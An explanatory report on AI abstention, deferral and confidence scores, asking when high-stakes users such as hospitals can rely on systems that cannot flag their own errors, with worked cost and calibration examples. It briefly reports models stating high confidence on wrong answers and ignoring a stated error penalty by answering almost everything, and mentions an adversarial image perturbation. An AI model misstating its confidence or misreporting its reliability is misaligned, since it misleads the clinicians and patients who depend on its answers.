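# Relying on AI systems that cannot reliably flag their own errors in high-stakes work

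## What abstention, deferral and reliance mean

In machine learning, abstention means that a system declines to answer instead of giving its best guess. Deferral means passing the case to a person or another system to decide. Both need a signal of which answers are likely to be wrong, and many AI systems produce only a poor one. Some people conclude that nobody should rely on such a system for decisions that matter, such as a diagnosis or a drug dose.

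*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the worry with an invented consultation. A patient describes stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever to a medical assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The assistant diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 and urges immediate surgery. When the patient then mentions watery diarrhoea about five times a day, the assistant changes its diagnosis to a urinary tract infection, with a confidence of 95. In the contrasting version, the assistant first asks about diarrhoea, and its confidence is 60. It diagnoses acute gastroenteritis, with a confidence of 90, only after learning that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

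The consultation is fictional, but real models also sound about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* put 237 exam questions to four models and recorded a confidence score with each answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a score of 8 or higher to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but it would barely help a nurse decide which answers to look up.

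An unflagged error is a wrong output that carries no warning and that nobody is asked to check. Self-knowledge is a system's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones and to act on the difference; the term does not imply consciousness. A confidence score is a number attached to an answer that is meant to track how likely the answer is to be right.

### The reject option

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to answer only the cases that score above a cutoff and abstain on the rest, which researchers call selective prediction. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines it with two functions. The predictor f produces an answer f(x) for every case x. The selection function g equals 1 if the confidence score of x exceeds the cutoff, and 0 otherwise. The system gives its answer when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0.

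Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers, or E[g(X)], the average of g. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. With a loss ℓ that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where Y is the true answer. Suppose a scan reader faces 1,000 scans, answers 900 and gets 18 of those wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 18/900, or 2%. Had it answered everything and missed 30 of the other 100, its error rate would have been 4.8%.

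Neither figure covers the remaining 100 scans, which somebody still has to read. If a radiologist reads them and gets 10 wrong, the hospital has 28 errors in 1,000 scans, even with the machine's 2% error rate on the scans it kept. Deferral therefore needs its own measure. Ruggieri and Pugnana's version adds a third function to represent the human expert, and the total includes both the expert's errors on deferred cases and the machine's errors on the cases it keeps. It can also include a penalty for the expert's time, even when the answer is right. The designer can adjust the predictor and the selection function but has to take the expert as given, including any inconsistencies.

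The idea of abstention goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) dealt with characters blurred by worn printing or by noise in the reading device. VisionBib's annotated bibliography, *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, lists it as the first paper to introduce rejection into classification. Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision, giving a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He also considered fixing the share of characters the machine may reject and minimising the errors on the rest. His follow-up, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

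Ruggieri and Pugnana credit El-Yaniv and Wiener, writing in 2010, with a comprehensive theoretical analysis of selective classification and with the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Later researchers mostly either set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk. The second problem is Chow's alternative criterion of 1957 in newer notation. Chow assumed that the character styles and noise statistics were known, so he could calculate the chance of misreading a character. For a neural network or an LLM, the chance of error is unknown, and the confidence score is an estimate that may or may not be accurate.

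### Three reasons to abstain

A system may have reason to abstain because the question has no determinate answer, because the system lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the input is unlike anything in its training or testing. Distinguishing these reasons is useful because their remedies differ.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) uses the example of a classifier that labels tumours malignant or benign from two measurements of the cell nuclei. In part of the range the two kinds of tumour overlap, and those measurements alone cannot tell them apart. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that more training examples of the same sort do not help in such a region, because the inputs leave out something that matters. Another measurement might help. The invented appendicitis case is similar, since the three symptoms fit several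 illnesses and the right move was to ask for more information. For language models, a wider range of cases calls for abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets of questions on which a model should often abstain, including some that rest on a false premise, leave out a needed detail, ask for a subjective judgement or have no known answer.

When a system lacks knowledge, by contrast, the answer exists, and another system or a person may well have it. A language model may never have learned the fact. A simple classifier may be able to draw only straight boundaries where the true boundary curves, so it will keep making mistakes near the bend however many examples it is trained on. The sensible response is to use a better model or to defer.

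An input may also be unlike the data the system was trained on. Schuster gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a dog-breed classifier receives a picture of a cat, so every available answer is wrong. In the second, a classifier trained on summer photographs receives a picture of a dog in the snow, so the right answer is available but the system's guess is unreliable. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical model whose developers had it withhold predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues note that broken sensors and gradual change in the population also produce unfamiliar inputs. A difference between the cases in testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

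Much of the technical literature uses only two categories. Hendrickx and colleagues put overlapping classes and ill-fitting models under "ambiguity rejection" and unfamiliar inputs under "novelty rejection". This division is based on how a system can detect the problem. Schuster observes that a program can detect an outlier from the inputs alone, before making any prediction, whereas detecting an ambiguous case requires labelled examples and often the trained model. The three-way split is more useful for someone deciding what to do with an unanswered case, because it separates cases that need another test from cases that need someone who knows the answer.

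"Abstention" often covers both refusing a harmful request and declining because the answer might be wrong, but only the second bears on whether a model can detect its own errors. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in LLMs, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) rate a request on three scales: whether it has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether request and response accord with human values. A zero on any scale means full abstention. This suits a designer who wants one mechanism to decide whether a reply goes out. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be able to give the recipe correctly. Likewise, if a hospital assistant refuses half of all dosing questions under a safety policy, the refusals don't show whether it can detect its own dosing errors.

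### Where a confidence score comes from

A classifier's confidence score usually comes from the same calculation as its answer. The network computes a raw number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1. The value for class i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. For example, raw numbers of 2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" give 0.88 and 0.12. The largest value is the confidence score, and in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) the classifier rejects a case when this score falls below a threshold.

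The classifier's values must add up to 1 across the listed classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. If the classes are husky, labrador and dachshund, a picture of a cat still gets values for the three breeds that total 1, and "husky" could get 0.9. Detecting such inputs generally takes a separate check on how far they are from the training data.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Each token has a probability given everything before it. Researchers have derived confidence scores from language models in three ways.

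**Token probabilities.** A common method scores an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. These probabilities depend on the answer's wording and the context it appears in. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text in front of each answer when scoring it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, so rescaling the scores cannot undo the effect. A cutoff chosen under one prompt may therefore mean something quite different under another.

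A user can get a **stated percentage** by asking the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", the wording Kim and Kang used. As *ConfTuner* (2025) explains, the "80" in "Confidence: 80%" is a token like any other, drawn from the model's probabilities over possible numbers, although it looks like a report on the model's inner state. Extra training, which *ConfTuner* attempts, can make the number better match how often the model is right. Without it, the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which tested GPT-4 and other models of its period, every model stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 whether its answers were right or wrong. The token probabilities were also skewed upwards, but they exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers.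 When Kim and Kang gave models an answer to rate, the stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

**Agreement across repeated samples.** A model that picks its tokens partly at random can answer the same question several times, and the score is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples and scores 0.6. For free text, a person or another program must first judge which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement can help predict whether an answer is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, a study of models from 2023, one model's highly reproducible answers were right in 66 of 88 cases and its inconsistent ones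 in 5 of 13. These numbers are small, but 22 of the 88 reproducible answers were still wrong, and the method gives the highest score to an error that the model repeats every time.

None of these sources is clearly the best. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods from all three families on three sets of medical cases, giving the model each patient's information bit by bit. Some of the stated-confidence methods did better than the others on two of the sets and markedly worse on the third, so a method that works on one kind of case needs to be tested again on another. The choice also depends on access to the model. Ren and colleagues class 16 of the 27 methods as needing the model's internal values, which a hospital that buys a closed commercial model may not get, although some vendors do release token probabilities. Asking the model how confident it is and resampling its answers work with any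 model.

### Reliance, trust and high stakes

People rely on a system when they act on its output in a way that will go wrong if the output is wrong. Reliance comes in degrees. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the system's finding relies on it a little, while one who opens only the scans it marks relies on it a great deal. Trust is the user's expectation that the system will do well, and it usually leads to less checking. A system is trustworthy for a given task if its record on that task and the way it fails justify that expectation.

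Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night may rely on a scan reader that its doctors distrust, because the alternative is no reading until morning. Automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is trust that exceeds the machine's trustworthiness. In making the case for abstention, Hendrickx and colleagues list increased user trust among the benefits of avoiding mispredictions, and Ruggieri and Pugnana likewise link a system's knowledge of its limits to its users' trust. But an occasional "I don't know" might increase users' trust even if it fell on cases no harder than the rest, and they would then check less while the system's answers were no better than before. The argument against using systems that lack self-knowledge is about reliance, and it needs an answer whether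 or not anyone trusts them.

This report is also about high-stakes decisions, which the technical literature tends to identify by example. Ruggieri and Pugnana name the screening of job candidates, predictive policing, medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Three features seem to explain most of why such decisions are high-stakes. The first is the size of the loss. A wrong dose can kill, while a spam filter's mistake usually wastes a few minutes. The second is whether anyone can undo the loss. A bank can reverse a wrongful loan refusal if the applicant complains in time, but a surgeon cannot undo an unnecessary operation. The third is who bears the loss. A job candidate wrongly rejected by a screening program loses a chance at the job and may never learn of the error, while the employer who chose the program and its cutoff saves money on every application the program handles.

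All three features describe how software is used, not the software itself. The same language model can draft a hospital's newsletter and suggest a child's dose of morphine, with the same rate of unflagged errors in both.

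## Deciding whether a task needs a system that flags its own errors

The argument against relying on a system that cannot flag its own errors runs roughly as follows.

1. In high-stakes work, errors are costly.
2. Relying on a system is responsible only if its errors are rare enough, or if someone or something catches them in time.
3. This system's errors are not rare enough.
4. Only the system's own flags could catch its errors in time, and those flags are poor.
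5. Therefore nobody should rely on the system for this work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on the task as well as the system. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, but the others need some care too.

### How rare errors have to be

Errors in high-stakes work vary in how much harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Two dosing assistants could each be wrong in 2% of cases, with one misspelling drug names and the other occasionally suggesting ten times the right dose, and a hospital couldn't tell them apart by error rate alone.

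The second premise does not ask for perfection. Safety-critical engineering commonly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, as *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) points out, and that definition leaves room for some errors. A stricter critic might want a system that is never wrong when it answers and says "don't know" the rest of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that such a system would have to give something up. Their theorem uses three definitions:

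- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three properties. The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of mathematics and computation. Suppose the system, A, has to judge whether a given program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is another program, P, and a record of A's work on P. G checks that the record is genuine and that it ends with the verdict that P always stops. If either check fails, G stops at once. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's.

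If A is accurate, then P stops whenever G runs it, so G always stops too. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G always stops. But if A itself reached that verdict, someone could give G a copy of G and the record of the verdict, and G would have to return something different from what G returns. That is impossible, so A can never reach that verdict, even though its users can prove that G always stops.

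The theorem also holds for planning and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for a looser standard than accuracy, which only requires a system's stated probability to be within 0.25 of the true one. For any system that meets this standard and always finishes running, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

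How much the theorem limits a system depends on its definitions, which are very strict. A system counts as inaccurate if it gives one false answer in a million, and as less than human-level if it misses a single problem. The problems in the proof refer to the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the system could still solve a vast number of others, although they speculate that self-referring problems may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. A dosing assistant loses nothing by declining to answer such a problem. The theorem is a good reason not to demand zero errors together with the full range of human reasoning, but it doesn't help decide whether an error rate of 2%, or 0.02%, is low enough for a particular ward.

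### When a known error rate is enough

People already rely on tools that give no warning when a particular result is wrong. A laboratory test has a known error rate, but a doctor usually can't tell from a single result whether it is wrong. She allows for this by, for example, repeating a test that gives a surprising result or ordering a different kind of test before surgery. If this is responsible, an AI system's inability to reliably flag its own errors is not enough by itself to rule out using it.

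Reliabilism, a position in the theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies this idea to algorithms. It argues that belief in an algorithm's output is justified by evidence from outside the algorithm, such as performance metrics, sound methods of construction and the competence of the people who build and maintain it. The paper argues against the view that users need access to the algorithm's inner workings, but the same reasoning suggests that they don't need a warning on each case either. Other philosophers reach a similar position from the ethics of trust. They argue that trusting someone partly involves judging them morally, and that because a machine cannot merit such a judgement, designers should aim for reliability rather than trust.

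I find no reason in any of this to accept a bare average, however.

A reliable process must also work in relevant cases that have not come up yet, and a record of past cases is evidence of that only under certain conditions.

One condition is that the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose a test gives the right result for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, the test detects 950 of them and gives 450 false positives, so 68% of its positive results are right. If only 100 are ill, the test is still wrong 5% of the time, but it detects 95 and gives 495 false positives, so only 16% of its positive results are right. A doctor who learned how far to trust a positive result in the first group would trust it too much in the second.

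The possible loss from any one error also has to be limited. A hospital can budget for 200 errors a year that each cost about the same, because next year's total will probably be similar. If one error in 10,000 could kill several patients, a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Finally, the errors must not cluster. If a dosing assistant makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, its average error rate is 2%, but if all of those errors are among the 400 children it handled, half of the children got a wrong dose. Errors can also cluster in time, such as after a software update, or across sites, when many hospitals install the same model and get the same wrong answer to the same question.

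Laboratories check that these conditions hold. They run control samples with known contents and stop reporting results when the controls come out wrong, which keeps their error rate known. A language model that fills in one fixed form from one kind of document could be checked in a similar way. A model that answers whatever anyone types is harder to check, because the mix of questions can change from week to week and even the wording of a question can affect the answer.

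Some also object to counting errors at all, because a machine's mistakes may be unlike a person's. In a well-known demonstration, researchers made changes to a photograph of a panda that were too small for people to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A human expert with the same error rate would rarely make that mistake. Colleagues who know roughly what a person's mistakes look like know what to look out for, but they can't learn this from a machine's error rate. This seems a good reason to examine errors as well as count them, but it doesn't show that a system with few and mild errors needs to flag them.

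### What else can catch an error

The fourth premise is false for many tasks. A table of maximum doses can catch a tenfold overdose, a test suite can catch a fault in a program, and a pharmacist can query a prescription. None of these checks depends on the model's confidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* argues that trustworthiness is not a fixed property of a model or of any isolated piece of software. It lists runtime monitors, fallback policies and hazard analysis as possible evidence for safety. An engineer can supply all three for a model that cannot tell when it is wrong.

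Engineers do value a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and includes this ability as one of four dimensions of reliability. But a reactor's operators can get that warning from a separate sensor. Engineering practice therefore supports having a warning from some part of the overall setup, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise.

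Some tasks come close to needing a system that flags its own errors. If a clinic uses a model to interpret for a patient whose language none of the staff speak, nobody in the room can notice a wrong sentence. The same goes for a decision that takes effect before anyone can review it, or an analysis that takes as long to check as to do from scratch. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) expect the problem to grow because users find models' outputs harder to verify as they become more sophisticated. They conclude that honest communication of uncertainty becomes a safety requirement.

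Most tasks probably fall in between. The dose table catches the tenfold overdose but misses a normal dose of the wrong drug, and human reviewers miss errors too. So the decision depends on how many errors get past all the outside checks. If that number is acceptable, the hospital can do without the model's flags. Otherwise, good flags or another check might lower it enough.

Defenders of AI often add that human experts are overconfident too, and that hospitals rely on them anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect self-knowledge only from machines, but it is a weaker defence of any particular system, for three reasons.

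Hospitals seldom rely on a doctor's word alone. Nurses and pharmacists see the prescription, a colleague sees the patient the next day, and the patient can object. Relying on an AI system can be justified in the same way if its output goes through these checks, but not if the system replaces the people who do them.

Even overconfident doctors have somewhat different blind spots, so a second opinion is worth having, but a second copy of the same model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

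An overconfident expert can still give useful warnings. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time when she says she is 99% sure, and 60% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. She is overconfident in both cases, but her colleagues can still tell which diagnoses to check first. Comparing an AI system to overconfident experts therefore supports using it only if its confidence ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right about as well as the doctor's does, or if it can be used without such a ranking.

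### Abstaining, suspending judgement and hedging

So far, "flag" has meant any warning that an answer may be wrong. Philosophers have asked whether a machine that abstains is suspending judgement as a careful person does. Schuster says it depends on how the machine is built.

In what Schuster calls an attached system, one part of the program predicts and a separate part determines whether to abstain. The predictor has already output "malignant" when the second part checks whether that answer is certain enough. The system therefore abstains in response to a question about its answer, whereas a person who suspends judgement is responding to the original question about the tumour. In a merged system, abstention is one of the possible outputs, and the program learns to predict and abstain together. Schuster considers this closer to suspended judgement.

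A merged system can learn to abstain in two ways. A developer can label some training examples "abstain", so that the program learns this label the same way it learns "husky" or "labrador". Schuster objects that this makes abstention just another answer, and that people often can't tell which examples a machine will find hard. The developer can instead change the penalties in training to, say, 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining. The program then learns to abstain where the examples are unclear, which is more like a person who thinks the question has an answer but can't yet tell what it is.

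A hospital has less reason than a philosopher to prefer a system with error-flagging built into the model. It needs the system to abstain when its answer would be wrong, and a separate part that achieves this is more useful than a built-in mechanism that doesn't. The hospital can also add a separate part to a model that someone else trained.

Schuster's worry about abstention as one more answer has a practical counterpart in language models. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that adding an extra option to a question can make models abstain, even on questions they can answer. The correct answer was often still present in the models' reasoning and intermediate calculations. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that says "I don't know" has detected a likely error.

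Yona and colleagues think the choice between answering and abstaining is too narrow. They illustrate the problem with a simulated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated, but right and wrong answers often have similar confidence scores. To bring the error rate among its answers down to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. On 10,000 questions, it would give about 3,600 right answers and 190 wrong ones, and leave about 6,200 questions unanswered.

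Yona and colleagues propose instead that the model answer and express its uncertainty. Under this approach, which they call faithful uncertainty, the doubt in the wording should match the model's internal uncertainty, meaning how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. Abstaining discards the right answers along with the wrong ones, while hedging keeps them all as hypotheses for somebody to check. Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than error detection, because the wording only has to match the model's internal state, not the facts.

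The paper also answers some likely objections. Users may prefer decisive answers, but the paper argues that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without hedging everything. Other researchers believe models contain a hidden signal of truth that better methods could extract. Yona and colleagues welcome the search for such a signal but doubt that one exists for every obscure fact.

The proposal has two limits in high-stakes work. First, as the paper states, a model can be confident, consistent and wrong. The paper calls these cases "honest mistakes", and only more knowledge would remove them. They are the errors that reach the user unflagged. Second, some decisions cannot be hedged. A doctor can use a list of three possible diagnoses with a rough likelihood for each, but a nurse told that a dose is 60% likely to be right must still either give it or wait, so she has to decide what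 likelihood is high enough.

### The rule for answering

If the cost of an error is known, a simple calculation gives the cutoff. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, and suppose the confidence c is the true chance that the answer is right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set out the expected score for answering:

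c · 1 + (1 − c) · (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, then λ = 1 and the system should answer when it is at least 50% confident. With λ = 9 the cutoff is 90%, and with λ = 99 it is 99%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule in reverse, starting from a confidence target t and setting the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). Its penalties of 1 for a 50% target and 9 for a 90% target match this formula, but its penalty of 2 for a 75% target should be 3.

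Abstaining can also have a nonzero score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If c is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is 2c − 1, so the system should answer when c is at least t. Chow's rule, in the form Schuster gives, sets a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and α for abstaining. The expected penalty for answering is 1 − c, so the system should abstain when c is below 1 − α. An α of 0.2 gives a cutoff of 80%, and an α of 0.01 gives 99%, the same as λ = 99. In every version, the cutoff depends only on how much worse an error is than abstaining, relative to how much better a right answer is than abstaining.

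The rule works well only if the confidence score is accurate. Suppose λ = 99 and a model assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. Under the rule, the model answers, and its average score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 99, or −9. Overconfidence does more harm at high cutoffs, because the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 99 at a 99% cutoff to 999 at 99.9%.

A model may also fail to apply the rule to its own confidence. Wang and colleagues told models from 2025 the penalty for an error, which they varied up to 100, but the models still answered almost every question. When the researchers applied the cutoff themselves, using each model's stated confidence, all ten models in their main comparison scored higher on a set of very hard questions. Every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right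 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) has since reported training a single model to follow whatever target the user states, and calls this the first success of its kind. Without evidence that a particular model can follow a stated target, it is safer to have a separate program apply the cutoff.

Somebody also has to choose the penalty, λ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the penalty should ideally reflect real harms, but that this is impractical for a general test of models because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital is in a better position to choose λ because it knows what it wants the system for.

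### What checking costs

The value of flags also depends on the cost of human review. In an invented example, a system handles 10,000 cases and makes 200 errors. Human review costs 5 per case and catches 90% of the errors in the cases reviewed. The system flags 1,000 cases, which contain 140 of the errors.

Suppose first that each uncaught error costs 500. With no review, the 200 errors cost 100,000. Reviewing everything costs 50,000 and leaves 20 errors, which cost another 10,000, for a total of 60,000. Reviewing only the flagged cases costs 5,000. Reviewers catch 126 of the 140 errors in those cases, which leaves 14 there and 60 in the unreviewed cases. These 74 errors cost 37,000, so the total is 42,000, the lowest of the three.

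Now suppose that each error costs 5,000 and everything else stays the same.

| Policy | Errors left | Total at 500 per error | Total at 5,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Review all cases | 20 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Review flagged cases | 74 | 42,000 | 375,000 |
| Review a random 10% | 182 | 96,000 | 915,000 |

At 5,000 per error, reviewing everything is the cheapest policy by a wide margin, although the flags are as good as before. The 9,000 unflagged cases contain 60 errors, so each has a 0.67% chance of being wrong. A review costs 5, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an error times 0.9 times the cost of an error exceeds 5. The chance must be above about 1.1% if an error costs 500, but only above about 0.11% if it costs 5,000, so the unflagged cases are worth reviewing at 5,000 but not at 500. Reviewing everything costs the same as reviewing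 only the flagged cases when an error costs about 833.

In the example, the flags save the most work at moderate stakes, where it makes sense to leave most cases unchecked. This goes against the original argument's intuition that a model's ability to flag its own errors matters most when the stakes are highest. At 5,000 per error, reviewing just the flagged cases would be better than full review only if the flags caught more than 95% of the errors in the same 1,000 cases. A hospital with such costs might do better to pay for more reviewers than to wait for a model that flags its errors more reliably.

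The last row of the table shows what happens if the flags are no better than chance. A random 10% of the cases contains 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 18 of them. This is slightly better than no review and much worse than full review at either price. If the staff believed the flags were good, they would think they had caught 126 errors.

The example generously assumes that there are enough reviewers for all 10,000 cases. A hospital that can review only 1,000 will want good flags however high the stakes are. The example also assumes that people catch 90% of errors whether they review 1,000 cases or 10,000, but reviewers who find an error in 14% of cases may well stay more alert than those who find one in 2%. At 5,000 per error, full review would lose its advantage if its catch rate fell below 67.5% while the rate for flagged cases stayed at 90%.

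The table also leaves out the option the original argument supports, which is not using the system at all. Suppose people could do the work unaided for 10 a case, or 100,000 for 10,000 cases. At 5,000 per error, they would have to make fewer than 10 errors for the total cost to be lower than that of the system with full review. If they could do that, the hospital should not use the system for this work, whether or not it can flag its errors.

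## Measuring whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

In the costing example, reviewing only the flagged cases was worthwhile at moderate stakes because the system had flagged 140 of the 200 errors. A hospital can't infer a figure like that from a system's accuracy, and the developer may not have published anything more informative. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration, so the hospital will probably have to run its own test.

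### Collecting the cases

For each test case, the hospital records the system's answer, its confidence score and whether the answer was right. The cases should come from the setting where the hospital wants to use the system, in the proportions found there. Past cases with a settled diagnosis are the obvious choice, although they may be easier than other cases. The test should use the same prompt as the staff will, since Kim and Kang showed that changing the prompt can alter both the scores and their order.

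The tester also has to find out what the confidence score measures. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) put 6,020 multiple-choice questions to a commercial model that returned a "confidence" with each answer. This score was the top answer's probability p, rescaled as (p − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n) for a question with n options. On a four-option question, a probability of 0.50 appeared as 0.33. Reading the score as a probability would have made the model look much worse calibrated than it was.

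Running each case more than once is also worthwhile. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares listed the same options in four different orders, the model changed its answer on 37.4% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with only 9.2% when they sent an identical request four times. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a single run would not have revealed the problem.

Free-text answers are hard to mark correctly, and marking errors can change which model's confidence seems most informative. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used a program to mark the answers of four small models and later checked it against 1,200 human judgements. The program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the marks, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative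 fell to third of the four.

### Three measures

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. The tester sorts the N answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where group m has n_m answers, a share acc_m of them right and an average confidence of conf_m. ECE stands for expected calibration error. The choice of groups affects the result. Suppose half of a system's answers have a confidence of 81% and are right 71% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 89% and are right 99% of the time. In a single 80–90% group the gaps cancel and the ECE is zero, but with a boundary at 85% it is 0.10. A plot of accuracy against confidence, with the number of answers at each point, is safer than the single figure.

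Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻).

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

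For the risk–coverage curve, the tester ranks the answers from most to least confident. If the system gives only the first i answers, then

coverage = i / N and selective risk = (errors among the first i) / i.

Plotting these for every i from 1 to N gives the curve. The area under it is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. That average weights the few most confident errors heavily, since one wrong answer at the top of the list makes the selective risk 100% at the first point. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports an image test in which a handful of such errors made the worse of two methods look better. Many of those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the reference answer is worth rechecking wherever a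 confident answer was marked wrong.

Traub and colleagues prefer to divide the number of errors among the first i answers by N instead of i. This gives the share of all cases that end as unflagged errors, which the hospital also needs for its costing.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 cases and get 800 right. System A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% to 700 answers, of which 665 are right, and 45% to the other 300, of which 135 are right. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, since 800/1,000 is 80%, 665/700 is 95% and 135/300 is 45%.

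The two systems differ in discrimination. Each has 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. For B, the right answer has the higher score in 665 × 165 = 109,725 pairs, and the scores tie in 45,550. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (109,725 + 22,775)/160,000, or 0.83.

If the hospital accepts only B's 95% answers, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 35/700, or 5%. This excludes 135 right answers and 165 wrong ones. A cutoff can't lower A's error rate, because it accepts either all of A's answers or none. The staff could drop some of A's cases at random, but about 20% of the rest would still be wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this constant error rate as the baseline that a useful score has to beat. B's 700 confident answers all have the same score, so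 a stricter cutoff can't bring its error rate below 5%.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a real model. They trained it to decide, before attempting a maths problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, compared with the 81.8% that would have been correct if it had chosen to solve every problem.

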